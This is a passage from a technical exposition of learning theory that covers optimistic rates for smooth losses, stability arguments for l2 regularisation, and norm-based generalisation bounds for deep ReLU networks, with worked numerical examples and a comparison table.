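Apart from the constant and the logarithm, $\sqrt{Hr}$ replaces the Lipschitz constant $\rho$, so the remaining class becomes simpler as the training loss falls.

The proof turns the slope lemma into a statement about pairs of outputs:

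$$(f(t)-f(s))^2\le6H\,(f(t)+f(s))\,(t-s)^2.$$

If two predictors have training losses of at most $r$ and their outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every training example, averaging the inequality over the examples shows that the root-mean-square difference between their losses is at most $\sqrt{12Hr}\,\epsilon$. A finite list of predictors that approximates the class to within $\epsilon$ therefore approximates the losses to within $\sqrt{12Hr}\,\epsilon$, so a shorter list is enough when $r$ is small. The rest of the proof converts Rademacher complexity into the lengths of such lists and back, which introduces the logarithm.

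The square in $HR_n^2$ appears when this bound is applied repeatedly. Consider a predictor with zero training loss and $\sqrt H\,R_n=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. If its expected loss is known to be at most $r$, the local complexity gives a new limit of $0.1\sqrt r$. Starting from $r=1$, the successive limits are about 0.1, 0.032, 0.018 and 0.013, and they settle at 0.01, the solution of $r=0.1\sqrt r$. In general, the equation is $r=\sqrt H\,R_n\sqrt r$, and its solution is $r=HR_n^2$.

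### The bound and its size

The full theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in the class:

$$L(f)\le\hat L(f)+K\left[\sqrt{\hat L(f)}\left(\sqrt H\,\ln^{1.5}n\;R_n+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)+H\ln^3n\;R_n^2+\frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right].$$

Here $b$ is the most that the loss can vary for a given label, and $R_n$ is the complexity on the least favourable inputs. For linear predictors $R_n$ is still at most $B/\sqrt n$. The excess loss $L(\hat w)-L^*$ is then, up to logarithms, at most of order

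$$\frac{HB^2}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{HB^2L^*}{n}}.$$

Ignoring constants, with $B=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $H=1$, this is 0.01 when $L^*=0$. When $L^*$ is 3 nats, the second term alone is about 0.17.

These figures show how the bound scales, but the theorem's guarantee is much weaker. Srebro and colleagues prove only that the constant $K$ is below 100,000. Even with $K=1$ and a training loss of 3 nats, the logarithms raise one complexity term from 0.17 to 4.8 nats and the other from 0.01 to 7.8.

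The gain is largest for the squared loss. Its slope grows with the output, so its Lipschitz constant over the class is of order $B$, and the Lipschitz bound becomes $B^2/\sqrt n$. In the example, this bound is 1, while the smoothness bound is 0.01 when $L^*=0$.

The same argument explains the faster margin bound for linear classifiers with no margin violations on the training set. Srebro and colleagues replace the straight ramp in the margin proof with a cosine-shaped one, which is smooth with $H$ proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. The term $HR_n^2$ then becomes $(B/\gamma)^2/n$.

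Smoothness is necessary for this rate. Srebro and colleagues construct a problem with $2n$ possible inputs, each on its own coordinate axis and labelled either $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. A weight vector of norm $\sqrt2$ fits all the labels, but $n$ examples reveal at most half of the signs. If the signs are random, the average absolute error on each unseen input is at least $1/\sqrt n$, so the expected absolute loss is at least $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.005 for 10,000 examples. The same errors give a squared loss of about 0.00005, because squaring makes small errors much smaller.

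### Why text keeps the slow term

The second term disappears only if some predictor in the class has an expected loss of zero. This is impossible for text, because many different tokens could follow most passages. Even a model that predicted the true probabilities would have an expected loss equal to the entropy of the next token, which is above zero.

Srebro and colleagues expect fast rates in practice because people try to choose a class with a small $L^*$. A richer class can lower $L^*$ only to the entropy of the text. The two terms of the bound are equal when $n=HB^2/L^*$, which is only 33 examples in the running case. For larger $n$, the second term dominates, so the bound is again proportional to $B/\sqrt n$.

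For cross-entropy, smoothness adds little at such losses. With $H=1/2$, the lemma limits the slope to $\sqrt{2f}$, which equals the Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$ at a loss of 1 nat. *Optimistic bounds for multi-output prediction* (2020) extends the approach to predictors with many outputs and reaches the same threshold using different limits. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. It also changes by at most $2\sqrt{\text{loss}}$ times the largest score change, where "loss" is the larger of the losses before and after the change. The second limit is tighter only when that loss is below 1 nat.

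An average loss of 3 nats can still include many easy tokens with near-zero losses and small slopes. A bound that contains only the average loss does not account for these small slopes, whereas Wei and colleagues' own bound scales its main terms by loss derivatives measured on the training data.

Any bound that depends on the norm alone must include the slow term. Srebro and colleagues show this with an example that uses noisy labels and the squared loss. In one version, 10,000 observations are spread over 100 coordinate directions, so each weight is estimated from about 100 observations with noise of variance 1. The best weight vector has norm 0.5 and $L^*=1$. The vector of norm at most 1 that minimises the training loss has an excess loss of at least about 0.0025, which is a quarter of $\sqrt{L^*/n}$, while the fast term is only 0.0001.

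The number of directions in this example grows with $\sqrt n$. If the number of weights $d$ stays fixed, the excess loss eventually stops depending on the norm. Srebro and colleagues describe how the excess loss falls under a well-chosen ℓ2 penalty for regression with Gaussian inputs of typical norm $B$, a true weight vector of norm 1 and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With $B=10$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $d=100{,}000$, it behaves like $B^2/n$ up to about 10,000 examples, then like $B\sigma/\sqrt n$ up to about a million, and then like $d\sigma^2/n$, which does not contain the norm. Norm bounds are therefore most useful when data are scarce relative to the number of weights.

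### Stability: a second argument for the ℓ2 penalty

Algorithmic stability can justify ℓ2 regularisation without reference to a class of functions. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a training method uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if removing any one training example changes the loss on any possible example by at most $\beta$. The expected generalisation gap is then at most $2\beta$, because the gap compares the loss on an unseen example with the loss on a training example, and swapping a single example turns one case into the other.

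Suppose that the loss is convex and Lipschitz with constant $\rho$, and write the penalty as $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. Removing one example changes the gradient of the training objective by at most $\rho/n$. The penalty makes the objective a bowl with curvature of at least $2\lambda$ in every direction, so its lowest point moves by at most $\rho/(2\lambda n)$. The output on any input then changes by no more than that, and the loss by at most $\rho$ times as much:

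$$\beta\le\frac{\rho^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

A stronger penalty makes the method more stable, but it also pulls the weights away from a good fit. Let $w^*$ be any predictor chosen for comparison. Since $\hat w$ minimises the penalised training loss,

$$\mathbb E\,L(\hat w)\le L(w^*)+\lambda\|w^*\|_2^2+\frac{\rho^2}{\lambda n}.$$

With $\|w^*\|_2=B$, the best choice is $\lambda=\rho/(B\sqrt n)$, and the last two terms sum to $2\rho B/\sqrt n$. For $\rho=1$, $B=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and each term is 0.1. The total of 0.2 equals the complexity term from the Rademacher theorem, although the two proofs have little in common.

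The gap is at most 0.1 on average over training sets. For a single training set, Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound at 95% confidence contains a term of about 24 in this example. For losses that are Lipschitz and $\lambda$-strongly convex, *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) gives a high-probability bound on the excess loss of order $\rho^2\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$, but with a constant of 1,310.

For smooth losses, Srebro and colleagues combine stability with the slope lemma. With the penalty written as $\frac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2$, the average effect of swapping one example is at most $32H/(\lambda n)$ times the expected loss. This gives an ℓ2-penalised predictor the same optimistic rate as before, without the logarithms. Ignoring constants, the recommended $\lambda$ in the running example is about 0.0002 when $L^*=0$ and about 0.0018 when $L^*=3$. Under this theory, the penalty should therefore be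 stronger for less predictable data, and there is no reason to expect ℓ2 regularisation to do badly on text.

A single averaged pass of stochastic gradient descent reaches the same rate without a penalty, as it does for Lipschitz losses. Srebro and colleagues prove this with much smaller constants. For $H=1$, $L^*=3$ and a comparison predictor of norm 10, the guarantee is about 0.27 nats, compared with 6.8 nats for the penalised predictor.

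Neural networks break the convexity assumption. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, but the scores of a network with several layers are not linear in its weights, so the training loss can curve downwards in some directions. This can cancel the curvature that the penalty adds. The objective may then have several separate minima, and removing one example can move the solution from one minimum to a distant one. The proof still works if $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh the strongest downward curvature, but a network trained with such a large penalty might not fit the data well.

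### Later optimistic bounds keep the norm

Later work has removed most of the slack in the constants. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, study linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise. They reduce a hidden factor of $200{,}000\ln^3n$ to exactly 1. Apart from lower-order terms, their bound is

$$L(w)\le\left(\sqrt{\hat L(w)}+R_n\right)^2.$$

A training loss of 3 and a complexity of 0.1 give a bound of 3.36. Since $R_n$ is still proportional to the norm limit $B$, the bound at zero training loss is still proportional to $B^2/n$.

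With the constant at 1, the bound also shows that a large norm can be harmless. A weight vector that fits noisy labels exactly has a squared norm that grows in proportion to $n$, so $B^2/n$ does not shrink as data are added. But when the inputs vary weakly in far more directions than there are examples, and a few further conditions hold, the bound for the smallest such vector approaches the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which is the lowest expected loss any predictor can have. In that limit, the generalisation gap equals $\sigma^2$, but a penalty cannot lower the expected loss any further.

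Other papers change what the norm measures. *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (Kuzborskij and Orabona, 2018) starts from a predictor learned on another task and trains a correction to it, penalising only the size of the correction. The excess loss falls as $1/n$ if the starting predictor has a small loss on the new task. For text, however, even the best starting predictor has a loss no smaller than the entropy.

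In online learning, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) describes a bound by Gao and colleagues that replaces the comparison predictor's loss with the squared gradients of that loss. Per example, the bound still contains the squared diameter of the set of allowed weights divided by $n$, plus a term proportional to the diameter divided by $\sqrt n$. The replacement does not make this second term vanish for text either, because the gradient of cross-entropy is zero only when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1.

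Zhou and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on square-root-Lipschitz losses, extend the Gaussian bound to a small neural network whose hidden units share one weight vector $w$ and differ only in their thresholds and output weights. The bound replaces the linear predictor's norm with $\|w\|$ multiplied by the largest absolute partial sum of the output weights, taken in order of the thresholds. Because this multiplies the sizes of the two layers, doubling the weights in both makes the complexity term four times as large.

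## Deep networks: how one norm becomes a product over layers

Doubling the weights of a linear predictor doubles its output and the norm term in its bound, but doubling every weight in a twelve-layer network can multiply the output by $2^{12}=4{,}096$. Bounds for deep networks therefore contain a product of norms, one for each layer, so modest changes in the layers' norms can change the bound by a large factor.

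### The size of the weights instead of their number

The older way to bound a network's generalisation gap is to count its weights. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For networks with $L$ layers of $h$ units each, it is about $L^2h^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound is useful only if there are more examples than that. *On the Generalization of Neural Networks* (Tsilivis and Zou, 2023) gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights that did well on new images after training on 1.2 million labelled ones.

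Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, offered an alternative in 1996. The paper studies networks of sigmoid units, which pass a weighted sum of their inputs through an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most $A$. Bartlett proved that the probability of misclassification then exceeds an error estimate, closely related to the squared error on the training set, by at most about

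$$(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of layers, $d$ the number of inputs and $c$ a constant. The number of units does not appear, so the bound is the same for a hidden layer of ten units as for one of ten million. But it gets worse very quickly with depth. If $cA=2$, the first factor is 8 for two layers, 64 for three and about $3\times10^{23}$ for twelve.

The proof replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only labellings that the class can produce with every output at least $\gamma$ above or below a chosen level. A network with small weights cannot move its outputs that far in many different patterns, however many units it has.

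### How an error grows on its way through the network

Later bounds mostly concern ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. Write $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$ and let the network compute

$$f(x)=A_L\,\phi(A_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(A_1x)\cdots)),$$

where $A_1,\dots,A_L$ are the weight matrices. From here on, $L$ is the number of layers, $\|A\|$ is the spectral norm and $\|A\|_F$ the Frobenius norm.

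Suppose that rounding the weights of layer $i$ changes its output by a vector of length $\epsilon$. The function $\phi$ never moves two vectors further apart, and layer $i+1$ stretches the difference between them by at most $\|A_{i+1}\|$. The same happens in every later layer, so the change in the network's output is at most

$$\epsilon\prod_{j>i}\|A_j\|.$$

With twelve layers of spectral norm 2, an error in the first layer's output can grow by a factor of 2,048, and a change in the input by 4,096. With spectral norms of 1.1, the factors are only about 2.9 and 3.1. These are worst cases, which occur only if the error or change reaches each layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most.

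Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, extend the argument to changes in all layers at once. If each matrix $A_i$ changes by $U_i$, with $\|U_i\|\le\|A_i\|/L$, then for inputs of norm at most $X$ the output changes by at most

$$e\,X\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|\right)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|A_i\|}.$$

The factor $e$ appears because the changes also enlarge the matrices that errors from earlier layers pass through, by a factor of up to $1+1/L$ per layer, and $(1+1/L)^L$ is always below $e$. For a change of 1% in each of twelve layers with $X=1$, the bound on the change in output is about 1.0 when the spectral norms are 1.1 and more than 1,300 when they are 2.

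This sensitivity determines how rich the class is. If coarsely rounding the weights barely changes the outputs, a short list of rounded networks can approximate the whole class, and the bound for finite classes nearly applies. If later layers amplify the rounding errors, the rounding has to be finer and the list longer.

### Spectral complexity

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this idea into the best-known norm-based bound for deep networks. They define the spectral complexity of a network, which for ReLU networks is

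$$C_A=\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\left(\frac{\|(A_i-M_i)^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The (2,1) norm of the transposed matrix is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the units' incoming weight vectors. The reference matrices $M_i$ can be any matrices chosen before training. Zero is the simplest choice, and the identity suits residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input.

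Let $K_\gamma$ be the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all networks and margins at once, the classification error is at most

$$K_\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|_2^2}\;C_A}{\gamma n}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $h$ is the largest width of any layer and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The $n$ in the first denominator looks like the fast rate for smooth losses, but the square root above it sums over all the examples. If every input has norm $X$, the root is $X\sqrt n$ and the term is of order $XC_A/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. This is the linear margin bound with $C_A$ in place of the weight norm.

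When $M_i=0$, every ratio inside the sum is at least 1, so the second factor of $C_A$ is at least $L^{3/2}$, or about 42 for twelve layers. It equals this minimum only if every layer has just one unit with nonzero incoming weights. If each layer is instead a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix times a constant, the ratios are 1,000 and the factor is about 42,000.

With spectral norms of 1.1, the smallest possible $C_A$ is about 130. For a million examples and $X=\gamma=1$, this makes the main term 0.13 before constants and logarithms. In a version of the theorem with norm limits fixed in advance, Bartlett and colleagues multiply this term by $72\ln(2h)\ln n$, which is about 7,600 for a width of 1,000. The resulting bound on the error rate is about 990, which is vacuous even in this best case.

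### The proof: covering one layer, then the next

The proof uses the covering number of the class at scale $\epsilon$, which is the smallest number of networks needed so that the outputs of every network in the class on the training data are within distance $\epsilon$ of the outputs of at least one of them.

Consider a single layer with $d$ inputs, $m$ units and weight matrix $A$. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the layer's $n$ input vectors, so that $ZA^\top$ contains its outputs. Let $b$ be the Frobenius norm of $Z$ and $a$ an upper bound on the (2,1) norm of $A^\top$. Then $ZA^\top$ is $ab$ times a weighted average of matrices that each have one nonzero column, which is a column of $Z$ rescaled to length 1, with a plus or minus sign. There are only $2dm$ such matrices.

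Now draw $k$ of the simple matrices at random, using the weights of the average as probabilities, and average the draws. The expected result is exactly $ZA^\top$. The errors of the separate draws are independent and partly cancel, just as steps do in a random walk, so the root-mean-square error is at most $ab/\sqrt k$. At least one set of draws must do as well as the average, so $k=a^2b^2/\epsilon^2$ draws, rounded up, are enough for an error of $\epsilon$. There are at most $(2dm)^k$ such sets, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most about

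$$\frac{a^2b^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln(2dm).$$

For $ab=10$, reaching an error of 1 takes 100 draws, and reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000. The layer's width appears only inside the logarithm because it affects only the number of simple matrices to choose from.

The next step is an induction over layers. We approximate the first layer to within $\epsilon_1$, feed the approximate outputs into the second layer, approximate that to within $\epsilon_2$, and continue through the last layer. The final error is at most $\sum_i\epsilon_i\prod_{j>i}\|A_j\|$. Every choice for one layer combines with every choice for the next, so the sizes of the lists multiply and their logarithms add.

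The spectral norms affect layer $i$ from both sides. Earlier layers can enlarge its inputs by up to $\prod_{j<i}\|A_j\|$, and later layers can enlarge its error by up to $\prod_{j>i}\|A_j\|$. Let layer $i$ use a share $\alpha_i$ of the total error $\epsilon$, and write $r_i$ for the limit on its (2,1) norm divided by the limit on its spectral norm. Its contribution to the logarithm is then proportional to

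$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\prod_{j=1}^L\|A_j\|^2\right)\frac{r_i^2}{\alpha_i^2}.$$

The shares $\alpha_i$ must add up to 1, and the sum $\sum_i r_i^2/\alpha_i^2$ is smallest when $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $r_i^{2/3}$. The sum is then $\big(\sum_i r_i^{2/3}\big)^3$, and its square root is the second factor of $C_A$. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 in that factor come from dividing the permitted error optimally among the layers.

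Finally, an inequality called Dudley's entropy integral converts covering numbers at all scales into a bound on the Rademacher complexity, and the ramp from the linear margin proof turns that bound into one on classification error. A union bound over a grid of norms and margins then removes the need to fix them in advance.

Covering whole output vectors at once also removes the explicit factor of $\sqrt k$ for $k$ classes, which earlier proofs introduced by treating each output separately. The number of classes can still affect the bound through the last layer, whose (2,1) norm has one term for each output. In a language model, that is one term for every token in the vocabulary.

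### Why the product of spectral norms has to stay

A sharper proof could not remove the product, because some deep networks compute the same function as a linear predictor. Bartlett and colleagues construct such a network for any weight vector $a$. The first layer computes $\langle a,x\rangle$ and $-\langle a,x\rangle$ in two units. After the ReLU, the first unit holds the positive part of $\langle a,x\rangle$ and the second holds the size of its negative part. The middle layers copy these two values, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first, which gives $\langle a,x\rangle$.

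The first layer has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2\,\|a\|_2$, the last layer $\sqrt2$ and the others 1, so the product is $2\|a\|_2$. The class of networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most $r$ therefore contains every linear predictor with weight norm up to $r/2$. Its Rademacher complexity is at least as large as theirs. If all the inputs have norm $X$, the lower bound for linear predictors gives

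$$R_n\ge\frac{Xr}{2\sqrt{2n}}.$$

With a million inputs of norm 1, this is about 1.4 for $r=4{,}096$ and 0.001 for $r=3.1$. The network's depth makes no difference if the product is fixed.

The construction does not require the second factor of $C_A$, but *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) shows that the spectral norms alone are not enough. It gives data and a loss for which the complexity is at least of order $X\sqrt h\prod_i\|A_i\|/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $\|A_i\|$ is the limit on layer $i$'s spectral norm. For a width $h$ of 1,000, the factor $\sqrt h$ is about 32. With limits on the Frobenius norms, the lower bound has the same form without $\sqrt h$. For more than one layer, the construction of Golowich and colleagues needs an activation function that acts on several units jointly, so unlike the argument of Bartlett and colleagues,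 it does not directly cover ReLU networks.

As with linear predictors, both lower bounds concern the worst members of a class, and a trained network may be far from them.

### Frobenius norms: peeling off the layers

The Frobenius norm is closer to ℓ2 regularisation. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity of deep networks by a term of order

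$$\frac{X\,2^L\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof removes one layer at a time, starting with the last. The limit on that layer's norm factors out, as $W$ does for a linear predictor, leaving the length of a signed average of ReLU outputs. Removing the ReLU from this average multiplies the bound by 2. Repeating these steps for every layer gives the product of the norm limits times $2^L$, so a twelve-layer network has a factor of 4,096 in its bound even if every norm limit is 1.

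Golowich and colleagues reduced $2^L$ to about $\sqrt L$ by peeling inside an exponential function. For any positive $t$, Jensen's inequality bounds the average of a random quantity $V$ by $\frac1t\ln\mathbb E\,e^{tV}$. Take $V$ to be the best match with the random signs, summed over the examples. Each peeling step still costs a factor of 2, but the factors now multiply inside the logarithm, where $2^L$ becomes $L\ln2$. With $P$ for the product of the Frobenius limits, the result is

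$$nR_n\le\frac{L\ln2}{t}+\frac{t\,nX^2P^2}{2}+XP\sqrt n.$$

Choosing $t$ to balance the first two terms, as in the proof for linear predictors, gives

$$R_n\le\frac{XP\left(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\right)}{\sqrt n}.$$

For twelve layers, the factor in brackets is about 5.1.

One step of the proof shows that, under a Frobenius limit, a layer best matches the random signs when it puts all its allowed norm into a single unit. The worst-case network is therefore a chain with one unit per layer. If the weights after the first layer are positive, this chain computes the ReLU of a linear predictor, so its complexity depends on the product of the norms and not on the depth.

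Golowich and colleagues use a related idea to remove the depth factor from the bound. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, at least one layer of a deep network must be close to a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix reduces its input to a single number, so the layers above it compute a function of one variable, which adds little complexity. Their bound replaces $\sqrt{L/n}$ with a term of order $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million examples, this improves the bound only for networks with more than about a thousand layers.

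### PAC-Bayes: the sum of squares as the cost of precision

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro reach a bound much like spectral complexity by adding noise to the weights. PAC-Bayes theorems apply to models with random weights. They bound the expected error by the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the distribution of the weights and a prior distribution chosen before training. In this proof, the weights follow a normal distribution centred on the trained weights $w$, and the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. Both have variance $s^2$. The usual measure of distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then exactly

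$$\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2s^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of squared weights, the same quantity that an ℓ2 penalty adds to the training loss. But the denominator matters as much. The proof chooses $s$ small enough that the noise usually changes each output by less than $\gamma/4$, and the perturbation bound from above shows how small that is. When the product of spectral norms is large, the network tolerates little noise, and the same sum of squares counts for more. The final term is of order

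$$\frac{X}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|\right)L\sqrt{h\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|A_i\|_F^2}{\|A_i\|^2}}.$$

Bartlett and colleagues proved that this bound is never tighter than their own, ignoring logarithmic factors. The two bounds match when the layers have equal norms and the units within each layer have incoming weight vectors of equal length.

### How the bounds compare

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. The largest is the spectral norm, the sum of their squares is the squared Frobenius norm, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The table compares the bounds for a network with twelve layers of 1,000 units and $X=\gamma=1$. Every nonzero singular value is 1, so every spectral norm is also 1, and the units in a layer have incoming weight vectors of equal length. The entries leave out constants and logarithms,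 and dividing an entry by $\sqrt n$ gives the bound up to those factors.

| Bound | Rank 1, Frobenius norm 1 | Rank 4, Frobenius norm 2 | Rank 1,000, Frobenius norm 31.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* | 4,096 | 17 million | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Golowich and colleagues | 3.5 | 14,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bartlett and colleagues; Neyshabur and colleagues | 1,300 | 2,600 | 42,000 |
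| Counting weights | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

With a million examples, the entries shrink by a factor of 1,000, and only the bound of Golowich and colleagues for rank-one matrices falls below 1. For full-rank matrices, counting the weights gives a smaller number than any of the norms.

In this example, the spectral bounds are smaller than the bound based on the number of weights only if each layer's Frobenius norm is less than about nine times its spectral norm. For a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the Frobenius norm is about 16 times the spectral norm. As Neyshabur and colleagues point out, norm-based bounds can therefore improve on counting weights only if training has given the matrices some special structure, such as a few dominant directions or many inactive units.

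Reusing weights can make the product of norms even larger. A convolutional layer applies one small filter to many patches of an image. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, note that the Frobenius norm of the layer's full weight matrix is the filter's norm times the square root of the number of patches. With 100 patches in each of twelve layers, the product of the full matrices' norms is $10^{12}$ times the product of the filter norms. Galanti and colleagues prove bounds that contain only the filter norms. These bounds are possible because each unit in such a network receives only a few inputs, and they hold even if the patches don't share a filter.

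### What a product of Frobenius norms hides

The explicit depth factor in the bound of Golowich and colleagues is only $\sqrt L$, but the bound also contains the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which can grow exponentially with depth. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) considers layers of rank $r$ whose nonzero singular values are all 1. No layer can amplify an error, yet each has Frobenius norm $\sqrt r$. The number of examples needed for a useful bound grows with the square of the product, which is $r^L$, or $10^{12}$ for twelve layers of rank 10.

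Their alternative measures each matrix by the sum of the $p$-th powers of its singular values, for some $p$ between 0 and 2. At $p=2$ this sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and as $p$ approaches zero it approaches the rank. Take the same $p$ and width $h$ for every layer, set the reference matrices to zero, and write $s_{ik}$ for the $k$-th singular value of layer $i$. Apart from powers of the depth, the slope of the loss and logarithms, the main term in the number of examples needed is

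$$\sum_{i=1}^L\left(X\prod_{j=1}^L\|A_j\|\right)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\left(\sum_k\left(\frac{s_{ik}}{\|A_i\|}\right)^p\right)^{\frac{2}{p+2}}(2h)^{1+\frac{p}{p+2}}.$$

At $p=0$ the exponent of the product is zero, so the bound depends on the spectral norms only logarithmically. Each layer then contributes about $2hr$, roughly the number of values needed to specify a matrix of rank $r$. With the factors for depth, the number of examples required is of order $L^2hr$. For twelve layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, that is 1.4 million examples, compared with 144 million for a bound that counts all the weights.

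Larger values of $p$ help because trained matrices rarely have singular values that are exactly zero. The proof splits the singular values of each matrix at a threshold. Few can lie above it, so the proof bounds that part by counting parameters. The part below has a small Frobenius norm, so the proof uses a norm bound there. The theorem holds for all values of $p$ at once, so anyone applying it can choose the best $p$ for each layer after training. In a further version, Ledent and colleagues replace the product of the earlier layers' norms with the largest activation that occurs on the training data, which is often much smaller.

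### Only the ratio of product to margin counts

For a ReLU network, a large product of norms is uninformative without the margin. Since $\phi(cz)=c\,\phi(z)$ for every positive $c$, multiplying all $L$ weight matrices by $c$ multiplies every score, and so every margin, by $c^L$. It also multiplies the product of the spectral norms by $c^L$. If the reference matrices are zero, the second factor of $C_A$ contains only ratios of norms and does not change. The ratio $C_A/\gamma$ and the predicted classes therefore stay the same.

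A twelve-layer network with spectral norms of 2 and typical margins of 4,096 is the same classifier as one with spectral norms of 1 and margins of 1. Its margin bound is much better than that of a network with spectral norms of 1.1 and margins of 0.01. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same point about the Frobenius norm.

As in logistic regression, larger weights keep lowering the cross-entropy loss once a network classifies all its training examples correctly. The product of the layer norms can therefore keep growing during training while the margin bound stays the same or improves.

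### From the product to the sum of squares

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the sum of squared weights without changing the function or the product of the layers' norms. Suppose two layers each have a Frobenius norm of 1. Multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the output and the product unchanged but raises the sum of squares from 2 to 100.01, so an ℓ2 penalty favours the original, balanced weights.

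In general, let $P=\prod_i\|A_i\|_F$. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never below their geometric mean, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_F^2\;\ge\;L\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_F^2\right)^{1/L}=L\,P^{2/L}.$$

The two sides are equal when every layer has the norm $P^{1/L}$, and rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can always achieve this. The smallest sum of squares among rescalings with the same product is therefore $LP^{2/L}$. Minimising the training loss plus $\frac\lambda2$ times the sum of squares gives the same result as minimising

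$$\hat L(f)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,L\,P^{2/L}.$$

This connects ℓ2 regularisation to the theory. A solution of the penalised problem has the lowest training loss among all networks whose product of Frobenius norms is no larger than its own. Limiting the sum of squared norms to $S$ also limits the product to $(S/L)^{L/2}$, so the bound of Golowich and colleagues applies to every network within the limit.

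With twelve layers, a product of layer norms of 4,096 corresponds to a sum of squared norms of 48. Doubling the product doubles the bound but raises the sum of squares only to 54. Raising the limit on the sum of squares from 12 to 48 multiplies the bound by 4,096.

A limit taken from the theorem would also be far too strict. With a million examples and $X=1$, the bound on the complexity is below 1 only if $P$ is below about 197, which means a sum of squares of at most 29. Spread over twelve 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this leaves a typical weight of about 0.0016. A common initialisation for ReLU networks draws weights with variance $2/h$, so a typical weight is 0.045 and $P$ is about $6\times10^{19}$ before training starts.

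The penalty also acts on the Frobenius norm of each matrix rather than on its largest singular value, which the spectral bounds use. It can halve the Frobenius norm by shrinking hundreds of small singular values while the largest one, and with it the worst-case amplification of errors, stays the same. If the penalty shrinks all the weights in equal proportion, the margins shrink along with the product of spectral norms, so the margin bound does not change. For example, reducing every weight in a twelve-layer network by 5% cuts both nearly in half. This fits Bartlett and colleagues' finding that ℓ2 regularisation did not visibly improve an image classifier's margins relative to its spectral complexity.

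The sum of squares can favour low rank, however, which the bounds of Ledent and colleagues reward. They cite a theorem about linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions and so compute $Ax$ for a single matrix $A=B_L\cdots B_1$. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest sum of squares that produces $A$ is

$$\min\sum_{i=1}^L\|B_i\|_F^2=L\sum_k s_k^{2/L},$$

where $s_k$ are the singular values of $A$. Compare a matrix that has a single nonzero singular value of 10 with a matrix that has ten singular values of 1. With one layer, the penalties are 100 and 10, so ℓ2 regularisation favours the matrix of rank ten. With two layers, both are 20. With twelve layers, they are about 18 and 120, and the penalty strongly favours rank one. The same penalty on the weights can thus favour opposite kinds of function in shallow and deep networks.

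Something similar happens in a ReLU network with two layers and one output. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight vector $w_j$ and an outgoing weight $a_j$. Scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, and can lower their combined ℓ2 penalty to a minimum of $2|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_2$. Summed over the hidden units, this is an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to switch some units off completely. Neyshabur's thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), describes this as an equivalence between ℓ2 regularisation and "convex neural networks", which can have any number of hidden units.

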